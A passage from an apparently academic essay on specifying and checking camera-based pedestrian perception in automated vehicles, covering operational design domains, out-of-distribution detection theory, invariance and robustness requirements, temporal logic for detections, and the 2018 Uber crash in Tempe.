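The postcondition could cover only visible pedestrians, but then "visible" must be defined. The definition could use the scene instead of the image and require, for example, that at least half of a pedestrian's body has an unobstructed line to the camera. This threshold is arbitrary but perhaps tolerable. A child 0.3 m wide who steps out sideways at 1 m/s goes from hidden to half visible in 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 m.

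A camera can miss an object even when it has an unobstructed line of sight. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash in which, as the manufacturer admitted, the camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. To excuse such cases, "visible" would have to mean distinguishable in the image, and the definition would then have to name an observer. If the observer is an attentive human, the definition again depends on human perception, which nobody has formalised. If the observer is the network itself, every network satisfies the postcondition, because it only requires the network to detect whatever it detects.

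The repair also drops the hidden child from the requirement, although a careful driver slows down beside a parked van because a child could be behind it. A better output would mark the space behind the van as unknown. That output is correct in both scenes, and the controller can treat unknown space as possibly occupied. This changes the task from finding every pedestrian to reporting where one could be, so the controller's specification must cover what the car does near such spaces.

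### Answers that are easy to check

A specification does not have to provide a method, which is an objection to Bollig's remark that anyone who could define a dog in pixels would probably not need the network. When factoring a number n, for example, the postcondition is that p and q are whole numbers greater than 1 and p·q = n. A trivial program can check any answer with a single multiplication, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, but nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers that factors numbers hundreds of digits long. A network that proposed factors would therefore be valuable, even though the postcondition is easy to write.

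The objection is sound for specifications in general, but it does not help much with perception. Unlike the checks for factoring or CompCert's register allocation, a check on a pedestrian detector would itself have to find the pedestrians. Girard-Satabin and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who could reliably read the number and positions of pedestrians from an image would already have solved the original problem.

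Engineers can still check a detector's output when they know from another source where the pedestrians are, as on a test track where they placed the dummy themselves. But these checks only cover scenes that somebody has set up and measured, and a postcondition has to cover the others too.

### "Obstacle" instead of "pedestrian"

A car may not need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles to avoid collisions. Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with the stricter "detect obstacles within 10 metres". Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a component that meets the stricter requirement also meets the original. They think engineers could specify obstacle detection precisely and program it with lidar, radar and conventional signal processing. They also propose prohibiting machine learning for any safety requirement that ordinary programming can acceptably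 implement.

This objection weakens the argument. Engineers can define an obstacle physically, for example as any solid matter more than 10 cm above the road surface in the car's path. A wheelchair user, a mannequin and a person with a bicycle all count, and nobody has to decide whether each is a pedestrian. The definition refers to the world, not to sensor readings, so engineers must still show that the sensors register all such matter, and a child behind a van is still hidden from them. But they can study how a laser beam reflects from cloth or metal without defining "pedestrian".

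This definition causes false alarms. A drifting plastic bag meets it, and braking hard for the bag endangers the traffic behind. Exempting harmless objects brings back the problem of classifying them. A car also uses the distinction between people and things for other purposes. Salay and Czarnecki mention the case in which a vehicle must hit one of two obstacles. Their report also gives the more everyday example of predicting movement. A pedestrian may change direction at any moment, so the car should plan more cautiously around a pedestrian than around an object that only follows the laws of motion.

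### Labelled images as the specification

Taken literally, the training data that *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* calls an implicit specification do form a precise partial one. For N labelled images it is

F(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every i from 1 to N

A computer can check this postcondition directly, but a program that stores the answers for the N images and returns "no" for every other image also satisfies it.

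Unlike the formulas, labels record how people apply the word "pedestrian", including to wheelchair users and people with bicycles, provided that developers collected such images and told labellers how to label them. The white paper calls on developers to validate that the data are correct and complete. Salay and Czarnecki warn that dangerous situations are often rare and so may be under-represented, and that the images a vehicle encounters may drift from those in the training set.

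They propose using both. Developers would write the strongest partial specification they can and add requirements on the data set, which should cover high-risk inputs more densely. A formula can rule out an error everywhere it applies, and examples can illustrate a category that no formula defines. Even together, they do not determine the right answer for a new image of an unusual pedestrian.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest specification mining, in which a program infers a formal condition from examples of behaviour. They think such a "likely specification" could be good enough for testing a learned component. It is a weaker basis for a proof, because the inferred condition generalises from examples and can be wrong where examples are few.

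### Definitions from a simulator

Simulators offer a way round the grounding problem, because a simulator starts from a description of the scene and draws the image from it. The description lists the road, the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. CAMUS, short for Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators, makes this description part of the specification. Let g now stand for the simulator, which turns a scene description s into an image, and h for the perception component. The requirement is

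for every scene s: h(g(s)) = s

so the network must recover the description from the image. A more practical version allows an error of up to ε:

for every scene s: ‖s − h(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

Developers can leave out details that do not matter, such as decoration. A "pedestrian" is now whatever the simulator draws when the description contains one, and "leg" needs no separate definition. Proofs about perception and control also become separate, so if traffic rules change from one country to another, engineers can redo only the controller's proof.

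Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried the idea on a toy driving problem. Their simulator, a short Python script, drew black-and-white images of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels. Each white pixel was an obstacle, and the lower half of the image was a danger zone. A small network with two hidden layers had to output "change direction" if the zone contained at least one obstacle and "no change" otherwise. The researchers translated the trained network into logical formulas and used four general-purpose solvers to search for an image that had an obstacle in the zone but for which the network output "no change".

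The solver Z3 proved that no such image exists for any of the three sizes. It took 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3 pixels, 30.2 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. CVC4 proved the same for the two smaller sizes but reached its one-hour limit on the largest, and the other two solvers proved nothing. By the paper's count, there are 19,650 possible images for the 7 × 7 network, and its training and test sets contained 500 each, so the proof covers many images that the network had never received.

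The experiment shows that the method works from end to end, but it is weak evidence about perception. The count of 19,650 equals the number of 7 × 7 images with at most three white pixels, and a computer could run so small a network on all of them. More importantly, an obstacle in this problem is by definition a pixel with the value 1, so the argument's premise that nobody has a pixel-level definition is false here. Girard-Satabin and colleagues make this point when they explain why the toy problem does not need their separation of perception from control. They leave realistic simulators to future work, because a solver would also need a formal description of how the simulator draws its images.

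Even a realistic simulator can depict only what is in its catalogue. If the catalogue contains no wheelchair users, the specification omits them, and even a perfect proof does not show how the network treats one on the road. CAMUS therefore assumes, without proving it, that simulated images are realistic and cover sufficiently diverse situations.

Two scenes s and s′ can produce the same image, as when a van hides a child who is present only in s. The exact requirement is then impossible to meet. Girard-Satabin and colleagues reply that if the requirement allows a tolerance ε, different scenes need not produce different images. This works only if the scenes differ by at most 2ε, because the network returns the same estimate ŝ for both and ŝ must be within ε of each. If the description includes the number of children, which is 1 in s and 0 in s′, ε must be at least 0.5, and an estimate of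 0.5 children would pass in both scenes.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

"How do you specify 'a car'?" asks a slide in Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. The advice that follows is to begin with a requirement on the whole system, which does not mention the network's inputs or outputs. The paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry takes the same position: a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary, and the behaviour of the complete vehicle is usually easier to specify. For an automatic emergency brake, Seshia and colleagues write

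always: if the vehicle is moving, then dist(vehicle, object) > Δ

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula avoids the grounding problem in pixels because its terms describe the state s. Nobody has to compute the distance from an image in order to say what the formula means. It also separates serious errors from trivial ones. Seshia's slides show two images that a network misclassified in the braking example, one marked as not of concern and the other as a real hazard.

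"Object" still needs a definition, and the physical definition of an obstacle would be a start. Another driver can also make the vehicle violate the requirement by cutting in. These problems are familiar from writing other requirements, and engineers can work on them without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Seshia and colleagues are right that useful specifications exist at this level. The argument that no complete specification exists concerns only the perception component, so it does not contradict them.

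Specifying the vehicle does not prove that it meets the specification. Large systems usually have to be proved part by part, and Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when one part has no specification. In earlier work they derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for failures, not as a specification of the network. A proof about the vehicle therefore still needs its assumption about h, and someone has to say for which images that assumption should hold.

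## Which inputs a perception component may assume

The square root function has the precondition x ≥ 0. This precondition is exact, a caller can test it with one comparison, and a program proved correct under it returns the right answer for every x ≥ 0. Developers can write a precondition for a perception component h as a set of images, a set of conditions in the world, or a probability distribution over inputs, but none of these has all three advantages of the square root precondition.

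### A set of images

The input to h is an array of pixel values, so a condition on it can be exact. An engineer could require every value to lie between 0 and 255, and no more than 5% of the pixels to be at 255, where the sensor saturates. A few lines of code can check this for every frame. Salay and Czarnecki found that such range checks work as well around a learned component as around a programmed one.

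Such a check catches a broken or blinded camera, but it does not make the output correct. The detector may still miss a wheelchair user in a sharp, well-exposed image that passes the check. Salay and Czarnecki also propose that a monitor test the precondition during driving and treat the output as untrustworthy if the test fails. The precondition of their own pedestrian classifier is "true", so the test would never fail for that classifier.

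A much stronger precondition is "the image is one of the N training images". It guarantees a correct output if the network reproduces all its training labels and those labels are right. But it is useless on the road, because a camera practically never records the same million pixels twice.

The ideal condition lies between these two. It is the weakest precondition of h, the set of all images for which h gives the right output, but nobody can calculate it without a postcondition.

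### The operational design domain

Manufacturers usually describe the permitted conditions in terms of the world. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. In the standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sorts these conditions into three groups:

- scenery, such as the type of road, its lanes, edges and surface, and junctions
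- environmental conditions, such as rainfall, snowfall, wind, airborne particles, lighting and radio connectivity
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself

Engineers can turn such a list into logic. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes an ODD as a series of statements about attributes, all of which must be true:

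road type = motorway and pedestrian present = false and speed < 60 km/h

The plain-language version of this example allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, so the two already disagree about a car travelling at exactly 60.

ODD descriptions can also be machine-readable. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) encodes the ISO attributes in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. Its template rejects any description with a lane width outside the range 2.7 to 3.2 m. This catches mistakes in the description, but somebody still has to find out how wide the lanes are. ASAM, an industry standards association, publishes OpenODD, a common format for exchanging such descriptions. The vocabulary is less settled than the formats. Volkswagen's Andreas Richter said at an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear about what "ODD"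 and "scenario" mean, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

### Low sun on a clear day

Suppose an ODD requires daylight, a dry road and visibility over 100 m. On a clear winter afternoon, a car drives on a dry road towards a sun 5° above the horizon. All three conditions hold, but the sun dazzles the camera.

If glare washes out everything within 10° of the sun, it covers a disc with a radius of about 176 pixels in the camera model used earlier. A pedestrian 20 m ahead is only 90 pixels tall. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the pedestrian stands directly below the sun, the pedestrian's whole body lies inside the disc. The image may then be the same whether or not the pedestrian is there, as it was with the child behind the van.

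For the ODD to serve as a precondition in Hoare's sense, the following would have to be true:

for every s and e that satisfy the ODD: h(g(s, e)) is close enough to s

The three conditions restrict only part of the surroundings e, but the image depends on all of it. One permitted combination with the sun in the wrong place is enough to make the statement false. An ODD can still make correct outputs more likely by excluding night, fog and other conditions in which perception often fails.

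The obvious fix is to also require that the sun be at least, say, 20° from the camera's line of sight. The car can check this by calculating the sun's position from the date, the time and its location. This condition is too strict under cloud and misses sunlight reflected from a glass façade, but it is worth adding alongside the limit on saturated pixels, which would detect many of those reflections.

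The repair works only if somebody has thought of low sun. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or event where a vehicle drives. It therefore asks for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD. These do not help if the ODD omits the sun's position, because the vehicle will not detect that it has left.

The meaning of such an omission depends on convention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute that the specification does not mention may take any value, so every sun angle is allowed. Skoglund and colleagues prefer a restrictive definition, which permits only what the ODD lists. This is safer for things that can be absent, such as roundabouts. But if the ODD omits an attribute that always has some value, such as the sun's position, the restrictive definition would never permit driving.

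### Using perception to check perception

Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as evaluating the ODD specification on current conditions as measured by the vehicle's sensors. ISO defines the "current operational domain" as the conditions that currently exist around the vehicle. The measured conditions match the existing ones only if the measurements are right, and many of those measurements come from perception.

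Shakeri's motorway example includes the condition "pedestrian present = false". The car needs a pedestrian detector to check this condition. If someone walks onto the motorway and the detector misses them, the measured value remains "false" and the monitor reports that the ODD is satisfied, so the check fails at the same moment as the component it should protect.

The vehicle can check some conditions without its perception network, though each check has gaps:

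| Condition | Independent check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The road is a motorway | satellite position and a map | roadworks, an outdated map |
| It is daytime | clock, date and position | darkness under heavy cloud |
| The sun is not ahead | the same, plus the car's heading | reflections |
| The road is dry | rain sensor on the windscreen | a road still wet after a shower |
| The camera works | sensor self-test | a thin film of dirt on the lens |
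| No pedestrian is on the road | none without some form of perception | |

A second sensor with its own software, such as radar, can help with the last row. It is also a perception component, but it may not fail at the same times as the camera.

Standards leave most decisions about monitoring ODD attributes to the manufacturer. ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements from its scope, and Skoglund and colleagues found only limited guidance on real-time monitoring. Shakeri notes that a vehicle may have no sensor for some attributes, such as smoke, and that methods for measuring the others are largely unstandardised.

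### The distribution behind the training data

Machine learning theory usually assumes instead that the images a network receives in use come from the same probability distribution as its training images. In the driving loop of Peper and colleagues, the surroundings e are random draws from a distribution E, which stands for the environment where the vehicle operates.

The assumption is that two distributions are equal. Nobody can write E out, because engineers know it only through the data they have collected. The assumption also concerns many images together, so a single image can hardly ever disprove it. For example, a picture of a horse on a motorway may come from an unfamiliar distribution or be a rare draw from the usual one.

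Even when the assumption holds, it supports only a statement about averages. Suppose low sun affects 1% of images, and a detector errs on 50% of those and on 0.5% of all others. Its overall error rate is then about 1%. If someone then drives the car mainly west in the late afternoon, and low sun affects 40% of the images, the error rate rises to about 20%, although the network has not changed and no image is of a new type. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called distribution shift.

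Peper and colleagues therefore tie their safety guarantee to E and re-examine it for each new environment. Engineers collect driving data there and estimate how likely it is that the original model still covers the system's behaviour. This lets them measure an assumption that would otherwise go unexamined, but they do so before deployment, and the car does not repeat the check at a junction.

### Out-of-distribution detection

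Out-of-distribution detection tries to turn the assumption into a test that the vehicle can run on each image. A program gives every image, or every pixel, a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Engineers choose a threshold t, and the check is

accept o if score(o) ≥ t

Raising t makes the detector catch more unfamiliar inputs but also reject more ordinary ones. At 10 frames per second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly rejects only one ordinary frame in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. That is too many for a car that pulls over at each one. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the reaction to a real obstacle.

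*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows how researchers measure this trade-off. The researchers trained the detector on street images from Cityscapes. To create artificial anomalies, they cut objects out of COCO, a general photo collection, and pasted them into the street images at random sizes and positions. They tested the detector on five driving benchmarks. Three contain things such as animals and unusual vehicles, and the other two contain small obstacles such as boxes and debris on the road.

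One of their two measures is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The evaluators set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, then calculate the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. At a rate of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 pixels in a one-megapixel image without anomalies. The other measure, average precision, summarises over all thresholds what share of the flagged pixels belong to unfamiliar objects.

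The 95% refers to pixels, not objects. If a test set contains one cow of 95,000 pixels and ten boxes of 500 pixels each, a detector that flags the whole cow and misses every box reaches 95%. The benchmarks also test for unfamiliar objects, so a good result is little evidence that the detector would react to low sun. Cameras have ample test data, but the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that research on lidar is relatively limited and that no dedicated benchmark exists.

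A precondition should identify the inputs for which a network's output will be correct, but even a perfect detector would only identify unfamiliar images. For example, a network can correctly mark a horse as an obstacle even if its training data contained no horses, and it can misread a type of scene that was common in training.

### When such detection can be learned

An out-of-distribution detector is trained only on familiar images but has to recognise unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no learning method can do this in some settings, and gave conditions under which a method can succeed.

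The extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, gives the definition in full. The test data are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in unknown proportions, but the training set S contains only n familiar ones. Let R(A(S)) be the expected error of the detector that method A produces from S, and R* the lowest error that any detector of the permitted type could reach. Detection is learnable for a class of situations if some method A satisfies

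average over S of [R(A(S)) − R*] ≤ ε(n)

for every situation in the class, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. A situation here is a pair of distributions, one for familiar and one for unfamiliar inputs. For ordinary classification, theorists can prove such results without assuming anything about the distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection does not allow this.

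One obstacle is that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. If the same image can come from either, the best answer depends on how often each produces it, and the training set has no information about the unfamiliar one. But detection can be impossible even without overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that infinitely many situations are consistent with any finite training set. Suppose the training images include no three-wheeled delivery van. Such vans might be familiar but rare, or they might be unfamiliar. Both situations can yield the same training set, so the method produces the same detector for both, and that detector is wrong about the van in one of them.

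Garov and Chaudhuri also relaxed the definition, letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distributions, with no common upper limit. They showed that the absence of overlap is still not enough for detection, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it seldom rejects a familiar one.

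This is a real guarantee, but for a car it depends on how one measures distance. In raw pixels, a passing cloud changes the whole image slightly, while a distant pedestrian changes only a few hundred pixels out of a million, so the harmless change may well be the larger one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the separation may exist between the internal values of a suitably trained network, and many practical methods measure distance between such values. The check on a learned component then relies on what that component, or another one, has learned.

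Both pairs of results allow for detectors that work well in practice. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style, and Garov and Chaudhuri think common benchmarks may have such favourable properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence for the unfamiliar inputs that matter on the roads where its vehicles drive, but it can collect that evidence only for inputs it has thought of.

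### Requirements on the data set

Developers can also address the precondition before the vehicle drives, by making sure that the training and test data cover the conditions in the ODD. Salay and Czarnecki adapt software testing methods for this purpose. In their approach, developers divide the possible inputs into groups by characteristics such as lighting and weather. For each of the training, validation and test sets, they then choose examples from different combinations of these groups, including values near the boundaries.

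Four types of lighting, four of weather, three road surfaces and five road types give 240 combinations. Distinguishing "sun ahead" from "sun elsewhere" doubles this to 480. If developers cannot find enough images for a combination, they can collect more or remove it from the ODD. ISO 34503 similarly requires comparing the set of test scenarios with the ODD definition.

In ordinary testing, each group should contain inputs that the program treats alike. A tester can often confirm this by reading the code, but not when the program is a neural network. Without an extra attribute for the sun's position, the group "day, dry, motorway" contains both images with the sun behind the car and images in which glare hides a pedestrian. A thousand images from that group may include none with low sun.

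Salay and Czarnecki recommend denser coverage of high-risk inputs, which is sensible but conflicts with the assumption that training and road images share one distribution. If low sun makes up 20% of a test set instead of 1%, the detector in the earlier example has a measured error rate of about 10% instead of 1%. To estimate its performance on the road, testers have to weight each group by how often it occurs there, and they have to estimate those frequencies separately.

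Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, derive the design domain instead of assuming it. They start from the estimation error that a controller can tolerate and use data to find the conditions in which perception stays within it. This resembles Dijkstra's backward calculation, with measurements in place of a formula for h. They applied the method to a camera-based aircraft landing system, using simulated images and Google Earth data. The method covers environments that a finite list of parameters can describe, so engineers still have to decide whether to include a parameter such as the angle of the sun.

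## Requirements that can be written without defining the object

An engineer can require a pedestrian detector to give the same answer for an image and a slightly darker copy of it, even though nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. This requirement compares two outputs, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian. Other requirements compare an output with physical limits or with the output for the previous frame. If perception had a complete specification, all these requirements would be redundant, because they would follow from its postcondition. Without one, they can rule out errors that no other written condition excludes.

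### Comparing outputs for related images

Let F be the network and g a change to its input image I, such as darkening. Invariance means that the change does not affect the output:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Salay and Czarnecki give snow, lighting, season and clutter as examples of changes that should not affect a classifier's answer. Equivariance means that a change in the input causes a matching change g′ in the output:

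F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)) for every image I

If the transformation g moves a pedestrian 50 pixels to the right, the bounding box should move with it. One component may need some outputs to change with the image and others to stay the same. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, requires the position of the box to move with the object while its size and label stay the same.

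The right requirement depends on what the output means. A mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but a mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, so a sign classifier needs equivariance with a g′ that swaps left and right, not invariance. For an end-to-end network, requiring the steering angle to change sign under mirroring would be wrong on a German street, because the mirrored image shows the car on the left side of the road. The car should then move over to the right, but the mirrored command would keep it on the left.

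A less obvious problem is that the words "for every image" can rule out every useful classifier. Salay and Czarnecki's example of invariance is a pedestrian classifier and a g that moves the image one pixel to the right. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and black pixels fill the gap on the left, the whole image is black after 1,000 moves. The formula requires the same answer at every step, so every image must get the same answer as a black one. A classifier can therefore satisfy the formula exactly only by always answering yes or always answering no. To avoid this, engineers have to limit the total change, for example to shifts that keep the pedestrian in view. They can do that only for images in which they already know where the pedestrian is.

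Local robustness limits both the image and the change. For one given image I₀ it requires

F(I) = F(I₀) for every I in which no pixel value differs from I₀ by more than ε

With ε = 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a one-megapixel colour image has up to about 10 to the power 2.1 million such neighbours. If a person has confirmed that I₀ shows a pedestrian and the network detects one, local robustness means that the network also detects a pedestrian in every neighbour. Verification tools can sometimes prove this without checking each image.

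Local robustness also preserves mistakes, because a network that misses the pedestrian in I₀ must also miss the pedestrian in every neighbouring image. A badly chosen ε can also rule out correct answers. At night, the pixels of a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the background by no more than ε. One of the permitted changes then erases the pedestrian, and the network must still output yes.

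### Physical limits

The limit of 8 feet on a pedestrian's height restricts a single output. A limit on speed compares two outputs:

‖p(t + Δ) − p(t)‖ ≤ v · Δ

Here p(t) is the reported position of an object at time t, Δ is the time between frames, and v is the highest speed the object could reach. At 10 frames per second and with v = 13 m/s, which is faster than any sprinter, a pedestrian can move at most 1.3 m between frames. If the reported position jumps by 4 m, at least one of the two positions is wrong, and a program can detect this without the ground truth.

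A detector can also break the limit on pedestrian speed when it is correct, for example by marking a passenger behind the window of a tram travelling at 15 m/s. A frozen detector that repeats its last output never breaks the limit.

Some knowledge can only be used to check many outputs together. Salay and Czarnecki mention the known distribution of pedestrians' heights. One pedestrian 2 m tall is unremarkable, but if the average height across thousands of detections is 2 m, the distance estimates or the labels are probably wrong.

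### A detector that reports nothing

A detector that never draws a box satisfies all these requirements. It always outputs an empty list, so invariance and local robustness hold. Equivariance under movements of the boxes holds too, because an empty list has no boxes to move. The detector also meets any limits on the height and speed of reported objects, because it reports none.

A detector that reports nothing satisfies every requirement of the form "every reported object …", so at least one requirement must force it to report something. One way is to require the correct output on a labelled image, which local robustness then extends to nearly identical images. Another is to use lidar and the physical definition of an obstacle, and require that every group of laser points in the car's path that meets the definition lie inside a reported box. Harmless objects that meet the definition would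 still cause false alarms.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest using partial specifications throughout development to check data sets, choose a type of network, guide training, verify the trained network and check its outputs on the road. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews methods that add a penalty during training whenever an output violates a logical constraint. In one case, this raised average precision by up to 3.95% when only 20% of the training data had labels. Such a penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, so engineers still have to check the trained network.

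### A logic for consistency over time

Tests of detectors usually score each frame separately, so they overlook an object that flickers in and out of view. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, present Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formal language for requirements on a sequence of detections. Its main elements are:

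- □ (in every frame from now on), ◇ (in some frame from now on), ○ (in the next frame) and U (until)
- ∀ and ∃, which refer to all objects or some object in a frame and can store the time, so that a formula can compare an object now with the same object earlier
- C(a) and P(a), the class of object a and the detector's confidence in it
- σ(a), the region that object a occupies, with operations for overlap, union and area

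One of their requirements is that an object must not vanish between frames unless it leaves the image or something hides it. Slightly simplified, it is

□ ∀a: (confident(a) and away from border(a) and ○ gone(a)) ⇒ hidden(a)

The formula requires that whenever the detector is confident about an object a, a is not near the edge of the image, and no object in the next frame has a's identifier, then another object must be hiding a. It treats a as hidden if a's box overlaps another object's box, either in the same frame or from one frame to the next. It does not check which of the two objects is nearer, so it is also satisfied when a near car disappears in front of a distant one. In a crowded street, where boxes overlap constantly, it would miss many real failures.

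Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this formula to check the labels in KITTI, a collection of recorded drives. They found at least one inconsistency in the labels for hidden objects in 17 of its 21 recordings, which does not mean that most labels are wrong. In one recording of 390 frames, their program took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car was labelled "largely occluded" (mostly hidden) after being labelled "partly occluded" one frame earlier. Developers treat such labels as ground truth, and the formula found these errors without better labels to compare them with.

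They also ran the SqueezeDet detector on six KITTI frames covering 0.2 seconds. It labelled the same road user a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. This violates another of their requirements, that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. If that is too strict, engineers can require the right class in at least four of every five frames.

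A recording can also satisfy a requirement because the requirement never applies. One formula restricts what may happen after the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8. The detector makes no such report in the six frames, so they satisfy the formula. A useful report would therefore also give the number of times the requirement's condition was met.

STPL assumes that a tracking program gives each object one identifier and keeps it from frame to frame. Checking arbitrary STPL formulas can take impractically long, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted set of formulas for which the time grows only polynomially. Their program checks recordings after a drive and does not run in the car.

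### The crash in Tempe

In the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the test vehicle detected the woman with the bicycle well before the impact but kept changing its label for her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the changes:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | static |
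| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several changes between vehicle and other | static or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | static, partly in the car's path |

The changing labels did so much harm because the software used them to predict movement. Normally it combined an object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. For example, it usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also gave no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as static, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

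The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car was then about 24 m away. The system had first labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 52 m away. Within the software's own braking limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 m. The safety driver's inattention was also a cause. Fortune (2019) reported that the driver was watching a video on a mobile device.

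The requirement that an object keep its class would have exposed the fault. Even if "other" counts as not yet having a class, the label changed from "vehicle" back to "other" at some point between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, which is a violation. If the software had instead given her a new identifier with each new label, the class requirement would have held, but the old identifier would have vanished from open road. That violates the requirement on disappearing objects if the system was confident about her. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite this crash as a reason for such requirements. Their program works on recordings, so it could have helped only if labels had also flickered during test drives before the crash.

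Keeping the class constant would not have been enough, because a system that labelled her a vehicle throughout would have satisfied the requirement. A second requirement addresses the more serious fault:

history after a frame = history before it, followed by the new position

The software must keep an object's history when the object's label changes. This is an ordinary postcondition on program code, and engineers can write and prove it without defining a pedestrian. Uber changed its software to meet this requirement after its 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's final report. The company told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune reported. That is Uber's own estimate, and it covers all the changes the company made.

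### Using human tolerance as the limit

Invariance and local robustness both need a limit on the size of the change, and researchers have often chosen it for convenience. Hu and colleagues propose taking it from human perception. If people still recognise an object after a certain amount of noise, blur or rotation, the network must recognise it too. Their requirements have three parts:

- a change defined by a formula, such as random noise of a given strength
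- the range of strengths that people tolerate
- for each output, whether it should stay the same or change to match

They propose finding the range by increasing the strength step by step and checking each time whether it affects human perception. If nobody can see a change, it must not affect the network's output. If people can see the change but still recognise the object, engineers have to justify the requirement separately for each type of change. The method covers only changes that a formula can describe, so it does not cover a pedestrian putting on different clothes.

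Hu and colleagues demonstrated the method on one street image with one type of change, random noise. They used a formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, rather than human participants to predict whether a viewer would notice the noise. By this measure, noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible. They then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran the object detector YOLOv4. It mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original image.

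This shows how to test such a requirement, but the limit looks doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a typical change of about a quarter of the brightness range, which most people would surely notice. A limit for a safety requirement should come from tests with people, or at least from a formula checked against such tests. The failure at 0.001 does not depend on the upper limit, although one image is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

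The second change in YOLOv4's output is an improvement, since noise made the detector find a real car. It still breaks the requirement, because invariance requires the two outputs to agree regardless of which is right.

A more basic objection is that human tolerance need not match what is necessary for safety. In dense fog, people may fail to recognise a pedestrian in an image. The requirement then places no constraint on the network, although the pedestrian is in just as much danger. The requirement can also be stricter than necessary. A network that misses a parked car 200 m away in light rain may violate it without creating any hazard.

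Hu and colleagues reply that they specify only part of the minimum expected behaviour. Engineers can add stricter requirements for fog, or use radar, which is less affected by it. This is reasonable if people use the requirement as a test that a network can fail. If invisible noise makes a detector misread a street scene, that is evidence against the detector, whatever else safety requires. But a network that passes may still be unsafe, and the human limit doesn't show which violations matter most on the road.

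### Reference images instead of labels

STPL formulas refer to the classes that a detector reports, so engineers need a detector for every concept they want to mention. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace the classes with reference images. They use an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images of similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. Engineers choose a few images that show the condition they have in mind, and a program treats the condition as true when

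the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most ε

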